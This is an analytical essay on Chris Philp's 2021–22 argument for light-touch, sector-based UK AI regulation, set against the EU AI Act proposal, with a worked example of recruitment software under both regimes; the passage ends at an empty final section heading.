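# Chris Philp's case for light-touch, sector-based AI regulation and against the EU's approach, 2021–22

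## What was the UK deciding when Philp became technology minister?

Chris Philp, a Conservative member of the UK Parliament, was Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy from 16 September 2021 to 7 July 2022. He held the junior rank of parliamentary under-secretary at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). MDWiki's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* lists the post's responsibilities, which included digital regulation, the Office for AI, online harms and gambling. AI was one of many subjects he had to cover. Four and a half months after he took the post, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee questioned him about the online safety bill, which the committee's chair called a huge piece of legislation.

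When Philp became technology minister, the government was deciding whether AI needed its own law. The European Union had published a draft AI law in April 2021. The UK no longer had to follow EU law and had no statute specific to AI. The government was about to promise a white paper on AI (a statement of government policy, often published ahead of legislation) for early 2022.

### One law for AI, or many regulators

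Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to a technology across all sectors of the economy. Data protection works in much this way. A gym, a bank and a dentist all keep their customers' details under the same statute and answer to the same regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

Sector-based regulation leaves each existing regulator to govern AI within its own field, under the laws it already enforces, with no separate regulator for AI. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats software that looks for decay in dental X-rays as a medical product. When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates that use as part of financial services.

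The UK already had both cross-sector and sector-specific rules that applied to AI. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) lists data protection, competition and equality law as cross-sector regimes, alongside the sector regulators for finance and medicine. The bank's lending model therefore already fell under several bodies of law, none written specifically for AI. Ministers had to decide whether to add rules specifically for AI and, if so, how extensive to make them.

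### The European Commission's proposal

The EU set out to write one general law on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published on 21 April 2021, described its approach as horizontal. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, chose a regulation because this type of law binds people and firms in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. Some member states were already considering national rules on AI, and the Commission feared that differing rules would make it harder to sell the same system across the single market. The main legal basis was therefore the treaty article on the internal market, although protecting fundamental rights was also a stated aim.

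The draft defined AI very broadly, covering logic-based and statistical methods as well as machine learning. According to the European Scrutiny Committee's *Fourth Report of Session 2021–22* (2021), two UK government bodies, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, concluded that the definition could cover certain databases and weather apps. But a system that met the definition did not automatically face binding duties. Those depended on what the system was for, and the Commission sorted uses into four tiers.

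The Commission's proposal put a short list of banned practices at the top. It would prohibit systems that manipulate people subliminally, or exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It would also ban "social scoring", in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and then treats them worse because of the score. Police could use live facial recognition or similar tools in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing child, averting a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and would normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority.

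Most of the draft concerned the second tier, high-risk systems. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component in a product that already needed an independent safety check under EU law, such as certain machinery or medical devices. It also counted if its use was listed in an annex, which covered eight areas and included biometric identification, education, recruitment, credit, social security, policing and border control. The Commission could add uses later, but only within those eight areas.

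Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider would have to set up a process for managing risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the data, keep documentation and logs, give users proper information, and provide for human oversight. The system would also need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider would then carry out a "conformity assessment" to check that the system met these requirements. It could often do this in-house, but certain biometric systems and industrial goods would need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Providers would also have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them.

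Below this level, the duties were much lighter. Someone talking to a chatbot would have a right to know it was a machine, and anyone publishing a "deepfake", a convincing fabricated image or video, would have to disclose that it was fabricated. For everything else the Commission proposed only voluntary codes of conduct. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the draft, puts the vast majority of AI systems in this bottom tier and gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples.

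Penalties could reach €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. National authorities would do most of the enforcement, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board would help them coordinate. However, the European Scrutiny Committee noted that the Commission had included no specific means of redress for individuals harmed by a system that broke the rules.

The article on scope mattered most to British readers. It is Article 2 in the text that follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. The law would apply to any provider putting an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider was established, and to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output was used inside it. A Manchester firm that scored loan applicants for a Lisbon bank would therefore fall within the law even if its software ran only in Manchester.

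In the European Commission's press release *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager called the rules "innovation-friendly" and promised that they would intervene only where strictly needed. The European Data Protection Supervisor wanted stricter rules, including a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. Digital Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Apple and Facebook, complained that the requirements were not simple or clear enough and could deter start-ups. The member states and the European Parliament still had to agree a text, and a two-year run-in would follow, so the law was not expected to apply before 2024.

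### What the European Scrutiny Committee told ministers

The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, and EU law continued to apply during a transition period that ended on 31 December that year. The new law would therefore not bind the UK as it would a member state, but it would still have effects there. The most careful public account of those effects came from the European Scrutiny Committee, a House of Commons committee that examined EU documents. It considered the proposal on 23 June 2021 and wrote the same day to Matt Warman, then Minister for Digital Infrastructure at DCMS.

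British firms selling high-risk systems into the EU would have to meet the EU's requirements whatever the UK decided. If the rules required an outside assessor, the firm would have to pay one based in the EU, because British assessors had lost the power to certify goods for that market and the UK–EU trade deal had not restored it. Warman had conceded in a memorandum to Parliament that such firms would face "financial and administrative burdens". The Committee inferred more broadly that the EU's rules would influence how British systems were designed. It also pointed out that the EU openly hoped to base international standards on its own approach, which conflicted with the UK government's ambition to lead on standards for new technologies.

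Personal data was a more speculative worry. The EU was about to declare British data protection law broadly equivalent to its own, so data could keep flowing to the UK. If the UK later allowed uses of personal data in AI that the EU had banned, such as police facial recognition, those declarations might become easier to challenge in court.

The Committee focused mainly on Northern Ireland. Under the Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the Brexit withdrawal agreement, Northern Ireland still followed EU rules for most goods, but not for services. So the Protocol would not cover recruitment software or facial recognition in the street, but it might cover an AI safety component in a machine or a vehicle. Of the 19 EU product laws that the draft would supplement, 17 were already in force in Northern Ireland.

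Whether the new requirements would apply in Northern Ireland depended on how they were drafted. For vehicles and marine equipment, the Commission proposed to amend existing laws. The Protocol covered those laws as amended from time to time, so the Committee thought the changes would take effect in Northern Ireland automatically. For machinery, toys and medical devices, the Commission proposed separate duties that did not amend existing laws. These looked like a new act, which needed the UK's consent, although the EU could take "appropriate remedial measures" if the UK refused. Warman had treated the whole proposal as a new act. In its letter, the Committee disagreed and asked for an updated assessment.

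Under the Internal Market Act 2020, goods lawfully on sale in Northern Ireland could generally be sold in the rest of the UK. If Britain later set its own safety standards for AI in products, goods that met only the EU's standards might still reach British shops through Northern Ireland. The Committee did not see this as an immediate danger because the UK had no AI-specific standards to undercut.

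The Committee turned out to be largely right about the legal mechanism, though it seems to have mattered little. Ministers accepted in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Government Explanatory Memorandum* (2024), written after the EU had adopted the law, that several of the law's articles amended legislation on the Northern Ireland list, subject to a newer procedure for democratic scrutiny at Stormont. They expected "limited (if any)" practical impact, since those articles only require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes later technical rules. The rest of the law would need the UK's agreement, which the EU had not requested at that point.

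### The UK's own plans

While Parliament was examining the EU's draft, ministers were collecting ideas for regulation outside the EU. In June 2021 the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, three Conservative MPs led by Iain Duncan Smith, reported to the Prime Minister on how the UK might use its new freedom to change inherited rules. They recommended, among other things, removing Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions about people. DCMS opened a consultation on the article's future in September.

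In July 2021 DCMS published its Plan for Digital Regulation, which set out in general terms how the government meant to regulate digital technologies. The National AI Strategy later summarised the plan as saying that poorly designed or restrictive rules can dampen innovation, that well-designed rules can drive growth, and that some digital businesses were operating "without appropriate guardrails" because the existing rules predated them. Ministers also wanted to make more use of technical standards as a flexible complement to legislation. These standards are generally voluntary specifications that industry bodies agree among themselves.

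None of this was a stated objection to the EU's proposal. When an MP asked that month what the government made of it, the DCMS minister John Whittingdale gave a carefully neutral answer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Whittingdale (2021) noted the proposal "with interest", called it a matter for the EU's institutions and member states, and said the government was watching developments abroad to see whether they could inform the UK's own laws.

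The National AI Strategy followed on 22 September 2021, and Philp, six days into the job, gave a speech to launch it. Much of the ten-year plan dealt with research funding, skills and the spread of AI through the economy. In the last of its three parts, on governance, the government promised the white paper for early 2022 and assigned it to the Office for AI, a unit shared between DCMS and the business department.

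The starting point was a position from 2018, when the government had agreed with the House of Lords that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate "at this stage" and that sector regulators were best placed to judge what their own fields needed. The strategy contains a defence of that position. The harms that people attribute to AI are often older problems in a new form, and what counts as the AI part of a system keeps changing, so a law aimed at AI has a blurred target. AI also arrives together with other changes, such as the dominance of large online platforms, and its own effect is hard to isolate. Regulators had already begun to respond, and could act on a particular harm sooner than anyone could agree a regime for the whole economy. And whatever the overall scheme, somebody would still have to work out the detail use by use. (This last point tells less against the EU's draft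 than it might seem to, since the Commission too had attached its duties to particular uses.)

The same document acknowledges several problems. Different regulators might impose contradictory requirements on a firm working across several sectors. Their remits overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. Data protection law, the most prominent cross-cutting regime, might come to stand in for AI regulation generally, although many AI systems use no personal data. The work of international standards bodies might also overtake the UK's own efforts. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) already brought together the ICO, the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom to coordinate their work, but it was new and voluntary.

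The government therefore committed to testing its 2018 position against the alternatives. It could remove existing rules where they needlessly obstructed innovation, or keep the sector-based approach and make sure that regulators could work flexibly within their remits. A third option was to add cross-sector principles or AI-specific rules, to make the regulators more consistent with one another. In *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021), the trade body techUK noted that the government had questioned whether the sector-based approach was adequate, and said that technology-specific regulation would be undesirable and impractical.

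Ministers also briefly addressed the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which they said they took seriously. The term means a future system with broad, human-like abilities whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. The Office for AI was to coordinate work across government on assessing such risks. However, the three regulatory options all centred on existing regulators and their remits.

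The white paper did not appear in early 2022, and Philp left for reasons unrelated to AI before the government published its next major statement on AI regulation. Sajid Javid and Rishi Sunak resigned from Boris Johnson's cabinet on the evening of Tuesday 5 July 2022. Philp followed about 38 hours later, according to Inside Croydon (2022), a local news site critical of him. Gaming Intelligence, a trade publication that covered him as gambling minister, also placed his resignation on the morning of 7 July. In his letter, quoted in SBC News' *Chris Philp resigns from DCMS as Boris affairs hinder gambling white paper* (2022), he told Johnson that the Prime Minister should resign and that he could no longer serve under him. In public he cited the loss of public and parliamentary confidence and the importance of integrity in public life. Damian Collins replaced him the next day, and DCMS published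 its policy paper on AI regulation on 18 July.

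## What did Philp argue, and does the argument hold together?

Philp made his case over nine months in speeches, committee evidence, forewords, written answers and interviews, usually alongside other subjects. Readers have to piece the full argument together from short passages, only some of which are about AI.

### What he said, September 2021 to June 2022

Philp (2021) began making his case in *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, delivered in London on 22 September 2021. He promised to keep regulatory intervention "to a minimum", to use "existing structures" in general, and to approach the subject with a "permissive mindset". He made an exception for public harm "where there is evidence it exists". That wording puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a use of AI, whereas the European Commission's draft would have made providers of high-risk systems meet their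 duties before selling them. Philp did not draw this contrast. He compared the UK with Germany on how much money their tech firms had raised, without discussing European rules.

On 23 November a House of Lords committee questioned him about how regulators work together. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), he said that some jurisdictions take "quite an oppressive or heavy-handed approach", which may leave their citizens with higher prices or worse services. He then praised principles-based regulation, in which Parliament sets broad duties and regulators fill in the detail. He thought it could be a competitive advantage over the prescriptive approaches that "more Napoleonic code jurisdictions may favour". France, Belgium and Italy are the obvious candidates, since their civil law descends from Napoleon's code. Lord Vaizey, a former digital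 minister, asked whether he had a particular country in mind, and Philp said he did not. That denial is hard to believe, but the two men had been discussing online safety law, so the remark was not really a judgement on the EU's plans for AI.

His statements over the winter were milder. In December the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a unit within DCMS, set out how an industry might develop to check and certify AI systems. In his foreword to the CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), Philp compared this to "kitemarking", the British practice of putting a quality mark on products that pass a test, and hoped for "a competitive advantage over other jurisdictions on AI". He didn't mention the draft AI Act, though the CDEI cites it in the main text as an example of foreign rules that British exporters would have to satisfy. In a UK government press release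 the same month, he said AI's benefits depended on managing its risks and building public trust. In January he announced a pilot "hub" for technical standards in the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions leaving the EU in passing, but in the department's words rather than his. On 1 March 2022, in a written answer to an MP's question about the hub, he said standards, assurance and regulation could be "mutually complementary".

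Philp was much more direct in Manchester on 9 March. In *Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy speech at Digital City Festival*, he promised a competitive advantage from "light touch" regulation "now that we are out of the EU". He argued that the EU's over-regulation of genetically modified organisms had "stifled innovation in Europe", so that most of the innovation took place in the United States, and that Europe now risked doing the same with data. He then said, "Similarly with AI, we can adopt a proportionate approach". He extended his criticism to AI only through the word "similarly", and did not discuss anything the EU had proposed.

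Two weeks later, Philp took a different tone with researchers. In *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, he called the questions that AI and data raise "not national issues, but international". He praised a report on AI and climate change that British, German and Canadian researchers had written under French, Swedish and American oversight, and he drew no contrast with Europe. He also moved the white paper from early 2022, the date he had given the Lords, to "later this year".

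Philp returned to Brexit on 13 June, when the government launched its digital strategy at London Tech Week. In his foreword to the *UK Digital Strategy*, he wrote of using "the freedoms conferred by Brexit" to gain "regulatory competitive advantages in areas such as AI, data, and digital competition". Sandle (2022) writes in a Reuters article, *UK targets light-touch regulation to boost tech sector, minister says*, that he hoped for a "light touch, unintrusive, pro-innovation regulatory environment" outside the EU. Philp (2022) was more discreet in his statement to the Commons, *2022 Statement on the UK's Digital Strategy*, which referred only to "our regulatory freedom". In the government's press release for the launch, *New Digital Strategy to make UK a global tech superpower*, he compared unleashing the tech sector to Margaret Thatcher's unleashing of the market in the 1980s. He also wrote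 an article for City AM that week, *London's tech success can be the backbone of the nation's economy* (2022), in which the "benefits of Brexit" meant less paperwork on data, and he mentioned AI only as a technology to develop.

Philp did not name the proposed AI Act in any of these statements, though his letters to the European Scrutiny Committee or his oral answers in the Commons may mention it. The bluntest official sentence linking the EU to AI regulation in these months is in the body of the digital strategy, which is the government's text, and not in the foreword Philp signed. The UK government promised a light-touch white paper on AI, then immediately recalled the EU's "heavy-handed approach to regulating GMO" and resolved not to repeat it. The passage closely follows what Philp had said in Manchester.

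### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Technology changes faster than Parliament can legislate, so detailed statutes go out of date.
2. Heavy rules slow innovation, and consumers bear the cost.
3. Countries compete for technology firms partly through their regulation.
4. Creating, merging or splitting regulators is expensive and disruptive.
5. Having left the EU, the UK is free to set different rules.

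Therefore the UK should regulate AI lightly, through the regulators it already has, and will gain an advantage over the EU by doing so.

Philp did not present the argument as a list, and he made the points about statutes and about regulators mainly while discussing online safety. All five premises have some merit, but several support a narrower conclusion than the one he drew.

### Fast technology and slow law

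Philp told the Lords that it is "very difficult for statute to anticipate every scenario", and later events support him. The Online Safety Bill, which he was then helping to take through Parliament, became law only in October 2023. PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill* reports that the idea for the bill dated from David Cameron's time as prime minister, and that a later AI minister, Viscount Camrose, rejected it as a model for AI because it had taken so long. The EU had a similar experience. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, and the law adopted in 2024 had extra rules for general-purpose models, which have many uses.

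But Philp's own remedy was a statute. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Online Safety Bill would impose broad duties, such as protecting children from harmful content, and that the communications regulator Ofcom would spell them out in codes of practice, which it could rewrite if the risks changed in a year or two. This is a sensible answer to the problem of speed, and a law on AI could work the same way. So the speed of change is a reason to avoid detailed legislation, but not broad legislation. It is also a reason not to rely on existing law, much of which Parliament passed before anyone had the present uses of AI in mind.

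Philp told the committee that AI "can be used in ways that current regulation has not anticipated". When Baroness Buscombe interjected that it did not fit, he replied, "Right, it does not fit." He then promised a new approach that would be light-touch but would "address the regulatory issues that AI throws up".

This concession is the most important thing he said about AI that afternoon, because ministers' guidance can encourage a regulator to interpret its existing powers generously but cannot give it a power that Parliament never granted. If some uses of AI fall outside every regulator's remit, the government must either legislate or leave them unregulated. Philp did not say which he preferred, or how large he thought the gaps were. If they are small, his position still holds with a few amendments to existing laws.

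Philp's remarks to the Lords are also in tension with his speech at the AI Summit. In the speech, he wanted to act on harm once there was evidence of it. To the Lords, he favoured looking ahead so that unintended consequences would not "catch us by surprise". He gave the example of technologies, "possibly including AI", that had turned out to affect some groups of people unequally, which nobody would have expected without stopping to think about it. A government can look for evidence of harm and still wait to find it before acting, but it is unclear who would look for it in uses of AI that no regulator covers.

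### Genetically modified crops and the cost of heavy rules

Philp's main historical example of rules killing off innovation was genetic modification. He offered no figures for it, and the sentence about it in the digital strategy has no footnote, though most of the document's other factual claims do.

For crops, at least, the difference in outcome is real. By 2022 farmers in the EU were growing just one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it was in Spain. American farmers were planting modified varieties on more than 90 per cent of their maize, soybean and cotton land. The cause is harder to pin down. European governments stopped approving new modified crops in the late 1990s, but at about the same time British supermarkets were taking modified ingredients out of their own-brand food because customers did not want them. Strict rules and public distrust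 fed each other, and it would be difficult to say how much of the gap a lighter regime would have closed. (The UK was a member state throughout.)

If distrust did much of the damage, the example may even favour firmer regulation of AI. Philp accepted the general point in the Manchester speech. He warned that without public trust in how organisations use data, the country would risk missing out on the benefits, and he said good regulation could "enhance consumer trust". He cited financial technology as an industry that regulation had helped to grow.

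The two sets of rules also work differently. A modified crop needed a safety assessment and official approval before any farmer in the EU could plant it. Under the Commission's AI proposal, most systems would have faced no new binding duties, and many providers of high-risk systems could have checked their own compliance. A small firm would notice the cost of such checks, but they are much less restrictive than a licensing system in which governments can block a product for years.

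In one respect, the comparison supports Philp's argument more than he seems to have noticed. Since 1986, the American agencies for food, farming and the environment have regulated genetically modified crops mainly under existing laws, rather than a new statute for the technology. A big industry grew up under this sector-based system. This is only one case, and American consumers were less hostile to begin with, but it gives his argument for sector-based regulation some support that the failure of the European regime alone does not.

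Other evidence on the burden of regulation is mixed. In 2025 the EU proposed to simplify its own AI law, according to the UK government's *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)*. This suggests that the Commission had come to see some of the burden as avoidable. But in an earlier CDEI survey of businesses that planned to adopt AI, over a fifth named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier, so vague rules can hold firms back as well as strict ones. Philp gave no evidence that consumers in heavily regulated countries pay more for digital services, and in June 2022 his department was still asking for views on how to measure the effects of digital regulation.

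### Do countries compete on regulation?

Philp cited many investment figures in his speeches. In Manchester he said that private British tech firms had raised £29.4 billion in 2021, twice as much as German firms and three times as much as French ones, and that the UK had 120 "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion.

These numbers show that the UK was attractive to investors, but not that light regulation was the reason, because UK rules had barely diverged from the EU's at that point. The UK's data protection law was still essentially what it had inherited from the EU, and the reforms Philp was promoting had yet to reach Parliament. British firms had pulled ahead of German and French ones under much the same rules. Access to capital, universities and the English language are all plausible reasons. Regulation might still sway some founders choosing between, say, London and Paris,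 but Philp's figures don't show how many.

He also had two ideas of where the advantage would come from. In June 2022 it came from "unintrusive" rules. In the foreword for the CDEI it came partly from a new British industry, potentially worth billions of pounds, that would test and certify AI systems for others. These ideas conflict somewhat, because very light rules would give firms less reason to pay for an audit. The CDEI found that demand for such services was limited and came mostly from firms worried about their reputations, and it looked to regulators to increase demand by setting requirements that outsiders could check.

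### Keeping the regulators already in place

Philp was most persuasive on the risks of reorganising regulators. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that every reorganisation brings cost and uncertainty, and that staff stop concentrating on regulation because they are worrying about their jobs or about "a turf battle". He wanted a "very compelling and overwhelming case" before changing anything, but he put no figure on the cost. Lord Griffiths reminded him that his own government had merged the international development department with the Foreign Office "overnight".

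The committee had previously recommended a statutory body to oversee the digital regulators. Philp defended the voluntary DRCF instead, as "a well-calibrated step" in the same direction. He said a statutory body would have taken much longer to set up than the forum, whose four members could sort out overlaps, work on shared problems and perhaps exchange information about particular companies. He added that this was the right arrangement "for the time being". Lizzie Greenhalgh, the DCMS official beside him, said the department was already considering whether some coordination needed a basis in law. By June 2022 the UK government had accepted that voluntary arrangements would "in some instances" be "insufficient". The forum also lacked some regulators relevant to AI, such as the medical devices regulator, though this did not come up in the session.

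This is a good argument against rushing to set up a new AI regulator. It has little bearing on the EU's proposal, which let member states use existing bodies as regulators. The UK could likewise have put AI-specific duties into law and told its existing regulators to enforce them.

### Light-touch and sector-based are separate claims

How much the law demands of firms is one question, and who enforces it is another. Philp tended to answer both at once, but the Online Safety Bill shows that they come apart. The government gave the new duties to Ofcom, an existing regulator with related expertise, just as he recommended. There was nothing light about the regime. By his own account to the Lords, it included:

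- fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue, against a maximum of 6 per cent of turnover in the EU's AI proposal;
- personal liability for senior managers over the information their companies gave Ofcom;
- a power, as a last resort, to cut a service off;
- 300 more staff for Ofcom, and £110 million over three years from April 2022, most of it for the regulator.

Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (2024) reports a much smaller sum for preparing regulators to deal with AI, nearly two years after Philp left. The two sums had different purposes, since Ofcom was taking on a new regime, but relying on existing regulators is more credible when they are funded for the work.

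Philp could fairly reply that there was already plenty of evidence of harm to children online, and that he had promised to act on AI too where evidence existed. That would make his two positions consistent, but the case for a light touch would then depend on how much harm AI was doing or was likely to do, not on the cost of reorganising regulators. He said very little about how much harm that was.

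Later ministers have treated the two claims separately. In November 2025 the Labour minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, which is close to Philp's view. But according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Labour had announced in July 2024 that it would legislate to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models.

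### The freedom to differ

Brexit gave Parliament the legal power to write its own rules on AI, but that was not a reason to make them lighter. The government was using the same freedom to write demanding rules on online safety.

How much that freedom helps a firm depends on where it sells, since exporters to the EU must still follow its AI rules. The European Scrutiny Committee had raised the same problem with industrial machinery, of which the UK exported more than £9 billion worth to the EU in 2020. It thought exporters' obligations and the rules for Northern Ireland might reduce the practical benefit of diverging from EU standards. Northern Ireland has since become an issue for AI too. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament about a published EU proposal to apply the AI Act there to a limited extent.

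Philp was counting on the UK's online safety rules to change services in other countries too. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the UK was the second-largest market for most of the big online firms, so a company that had to change its service for British users might simply "make the same adaptation to cover the market globally". The EU's market is several times the size of the UK's. By the same reasoning, a British firm that wants European customers may build its AI systems to the EU's rules and sell the same version at home. Lighter British rules would then save it very little, and the gains would go mainly to firms that don't sell in the EU.

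## How did the UK plan differ in practice from the EU AI Act?

Eleven days after Philp resigned from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, it published its plan for regulating AI, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). Nadine Dorries, then Secretary of State, signed the foreword. Officials had presumably drafted most of the plan while Philp was still the responsible minister, but it does not mention him. The 19-page consultation document moved the white paper back again, to late 2022.

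### Six principles without legal force

DCMS proposed six principles for regulators in every sector to apply:

- make sure that firms use AI safely;
- make sure that systems are technically secure and work as designed;
- make AI appropriately transparent and explainable;
- build considerations of fairness into it;
- hold an identifiable person or company responsible for it;
- make clear how people can contest an outcome or seek redress.

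Each regulator would decide what a word like "fairness" meant in its field and whether it mattered there. The principles would have no statutory force "in the first instance". DCMS asked regulators to try guidance or voluntary measures first, and to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk". Existing law would bind firms as before, and DCMS thought a regulator might still prohibit unexplainable decisions altogether in some settings, such as a tribunal where people have a right to challenge the reasoning against them.

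In the paper, DCMS wrote that the EU had based its proposal on product safety law and so had "a relatively fixed definition" of AI, which did not capture all of AI's uses and could hinder innovation. The UK would instead describe two characteristics of AI, adaptiveness and autonomy, and let regulators write their own detailed definitions. An adaptive system learns from data, and its logic may be hard to explain. An autonomous system can act without a person's continuous control.

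DCMS also objected to "a single framework with a fixed, central list of risks and mitigations". It argued that similar tools can carry different risks in different settings and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. The description fits the Commission's draft, and a footnote cites a report on AI regulation in Europe, but DCMS did not name the EU in that passage.

The complaint about the definition had some merit. Two British government bodies had already warned that it might cover weather apps. The Council of the European Union, gathering comments on the draft that autumn, recorded the opposite worry, that a definition based on software would miss AI that exists purely as hardware. But the Commission had kept the power to update its list of AI techniques, so the definition was less fixed than DCMS implied. The EU later changed the definition, and the version in the law it adopted in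 2024 refers to autonomy and adaptiveness, the two characteristics DCMS had picked.

The complaint about context was less fair, because the Commission had attached its duties to particular uses of AI. However, its draft had no general exemption for harmless systems that fell within a listed use. EU legislators later added one for systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, which suggests DCMS was partly right.

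Much of the paper matches what Philp had been saying. He too wanted to rely on existing regulators, intervene little, wait for evidence of harm and gain a competitive advantage. DCMS went further than he had in public by criticising the design of the EU's draft. (The written statement announcing the paper, in Hansard's *AI* (2022), does not mention the EU.)

DCMS also departed from the model Philp had praised to the Lords, in which Parliament sets broad duties and regulators fill in the detail. It proposed principles without legislation, so a regulator could decline to apply them without breaking any law. DCMS was more open than Philp about the existing system's weaknesses. It listed unclear laws, overlapping remits, unequal powers and gaps, and said it could not rule out legislation to deal with them.

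### Software that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical example, which Philp did not use, makes the difference clearer. Suppose a company in Leeds makes software that scores job applicants and passes the top twenty to the employer. The software has learned from past hiring decisions, in which most of the successful candidates were men.

Recruitment was on the Commission's list of high-risk uses in 2021, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, still gives CV-sorting software as an example. Under the 2021 proposal, the company would have had to do the following before selling its software in the EU:

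1. Set up a quality management system, and a process for finding and reducing risks to applicants.
2. Examine its data for possible bias, and make sure the data was relevant, representative and "free of errors and complete", which is a lot to ask of anyone's hiring records.
3. Build in automatic logs, and design the software so that a recruiter could understand and override its rankings.
4. Test its accuracy and security, and state the level of accuracy in the instructions.
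5. Write technical documentation detailed enough for the authorities to check all this.
6. Assess its own compliance, sign a declaration, add the CE mark that shows conformity with EU rules, and enter the system in a public EU database.

It would not have needed an outside assessor. The European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5 to 9 per cent of the price. A small firm with no quality management system would probably have paid much more.

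In the UK, the company could sell the same software without going through this procedure. British law would apply mainly to the way the company and its customers handled applicants' data, and to what happened once an employer started using the rankings:

- **Data protection law, enforced by the ICO.** The employer needs a lawful basis for using applicants' data, must tell them how it uses the data, and must assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. In 2022 the law also allowed solely automated decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances. Parliament relaxed that rule in 2025 but kept safeguards, including a right to contest the decision and to have a person intervene. The ICO can fine firms up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
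- **Equality law, enforced by employment tribunals and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).** If the rankings put women at a particular disadvantage, the employer is breaking the law unless it can justify them. A rejected applicant can sue. The EHRC can investigate but, as DCMS pointed out in a footnote, it cannot issue fines.
- **Rules on employment agencies.** In 2022 the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate enforced these, but they don't cover an employer that does its own hiring.

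Employers in the EU also have to obey data protection and equality law. The AI Act was to add duties for the software's maker to meet before anyone applied for a job. Without those duties, a biased ranking may come to light only if somebody investigates or sues, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to do either. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond said young people were missing out on shortlists "without even knowing that it is AI" (Hansard, 2026).

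But regulators do not have to wait for complaints. In 2024 the ICO published audits of firms that supply AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender or ethnicity from applicants' names. An existing regulator had therefore used existing powers to scrutinise the makers as well as the employers, though after the tools were on the market.

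The harder problem is that no regulator oversees recruitment as such. When a supermarket hires its own staff, the ICO can look at the data and the EHRC can look at discrimination, but no one is responsible for deciding what fair recruitment by software means. If the software marked people down for something irrelevant, such as the layout of their CV, and did so equally across all groups, that would probably not be discrimination in law. The ICO might argue that it was unfair processing of personal data, but the case would be far from certain. The EU proposal would at least have required the maker to measure and declare how accurate the software was.

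The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), uses a similar example. It describes a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates and may discriminate against groups that employers have tended to overlook. The government would encourage the EHRC and the ICO to work with the agency inspectorate on joint guidance about transparency, checks for bias and routes to redress. This would help a conscientious firm more than a rejected applicant, since the government would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage. If a risk fell between regulators' remits, they were to work with the government on possible remedies, which might include new legislation.

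### When the British firm has customers in the EU

If the Leeds company found a customer in Dublin, the EU's requirements would apply to it in full. It would also have to appoint a representative inside the EU if it had no importer there. Because makers of recruitment software could assess themselves, it would not have to pay for an EU-based assessor, a cost that the European Scrutiny Committee had foreseen for other exporters.

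The company would do most of the remaining work, such as testing the data and writing the documentation, only once for each product, so the version it sold in Leeds would probably meet the EU's rules too. The lighter British rules would still help it launch at home first and delay the expense until it had revenue, which could matter a lot to a start-up.

The government has accepted that some firms will follow EU rules whatever the UK does. In an August 2026 letter to a Northern Ireland Assembly committee, the Cabinet Office (2026) described businesses that supply machinery in the UK as "predominantly EU-facing" and expected most of them to meet the EU's AI requirements anyway. The letter does not cover software firms, which may export less.

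### From the white paper to the Digital Omnibus

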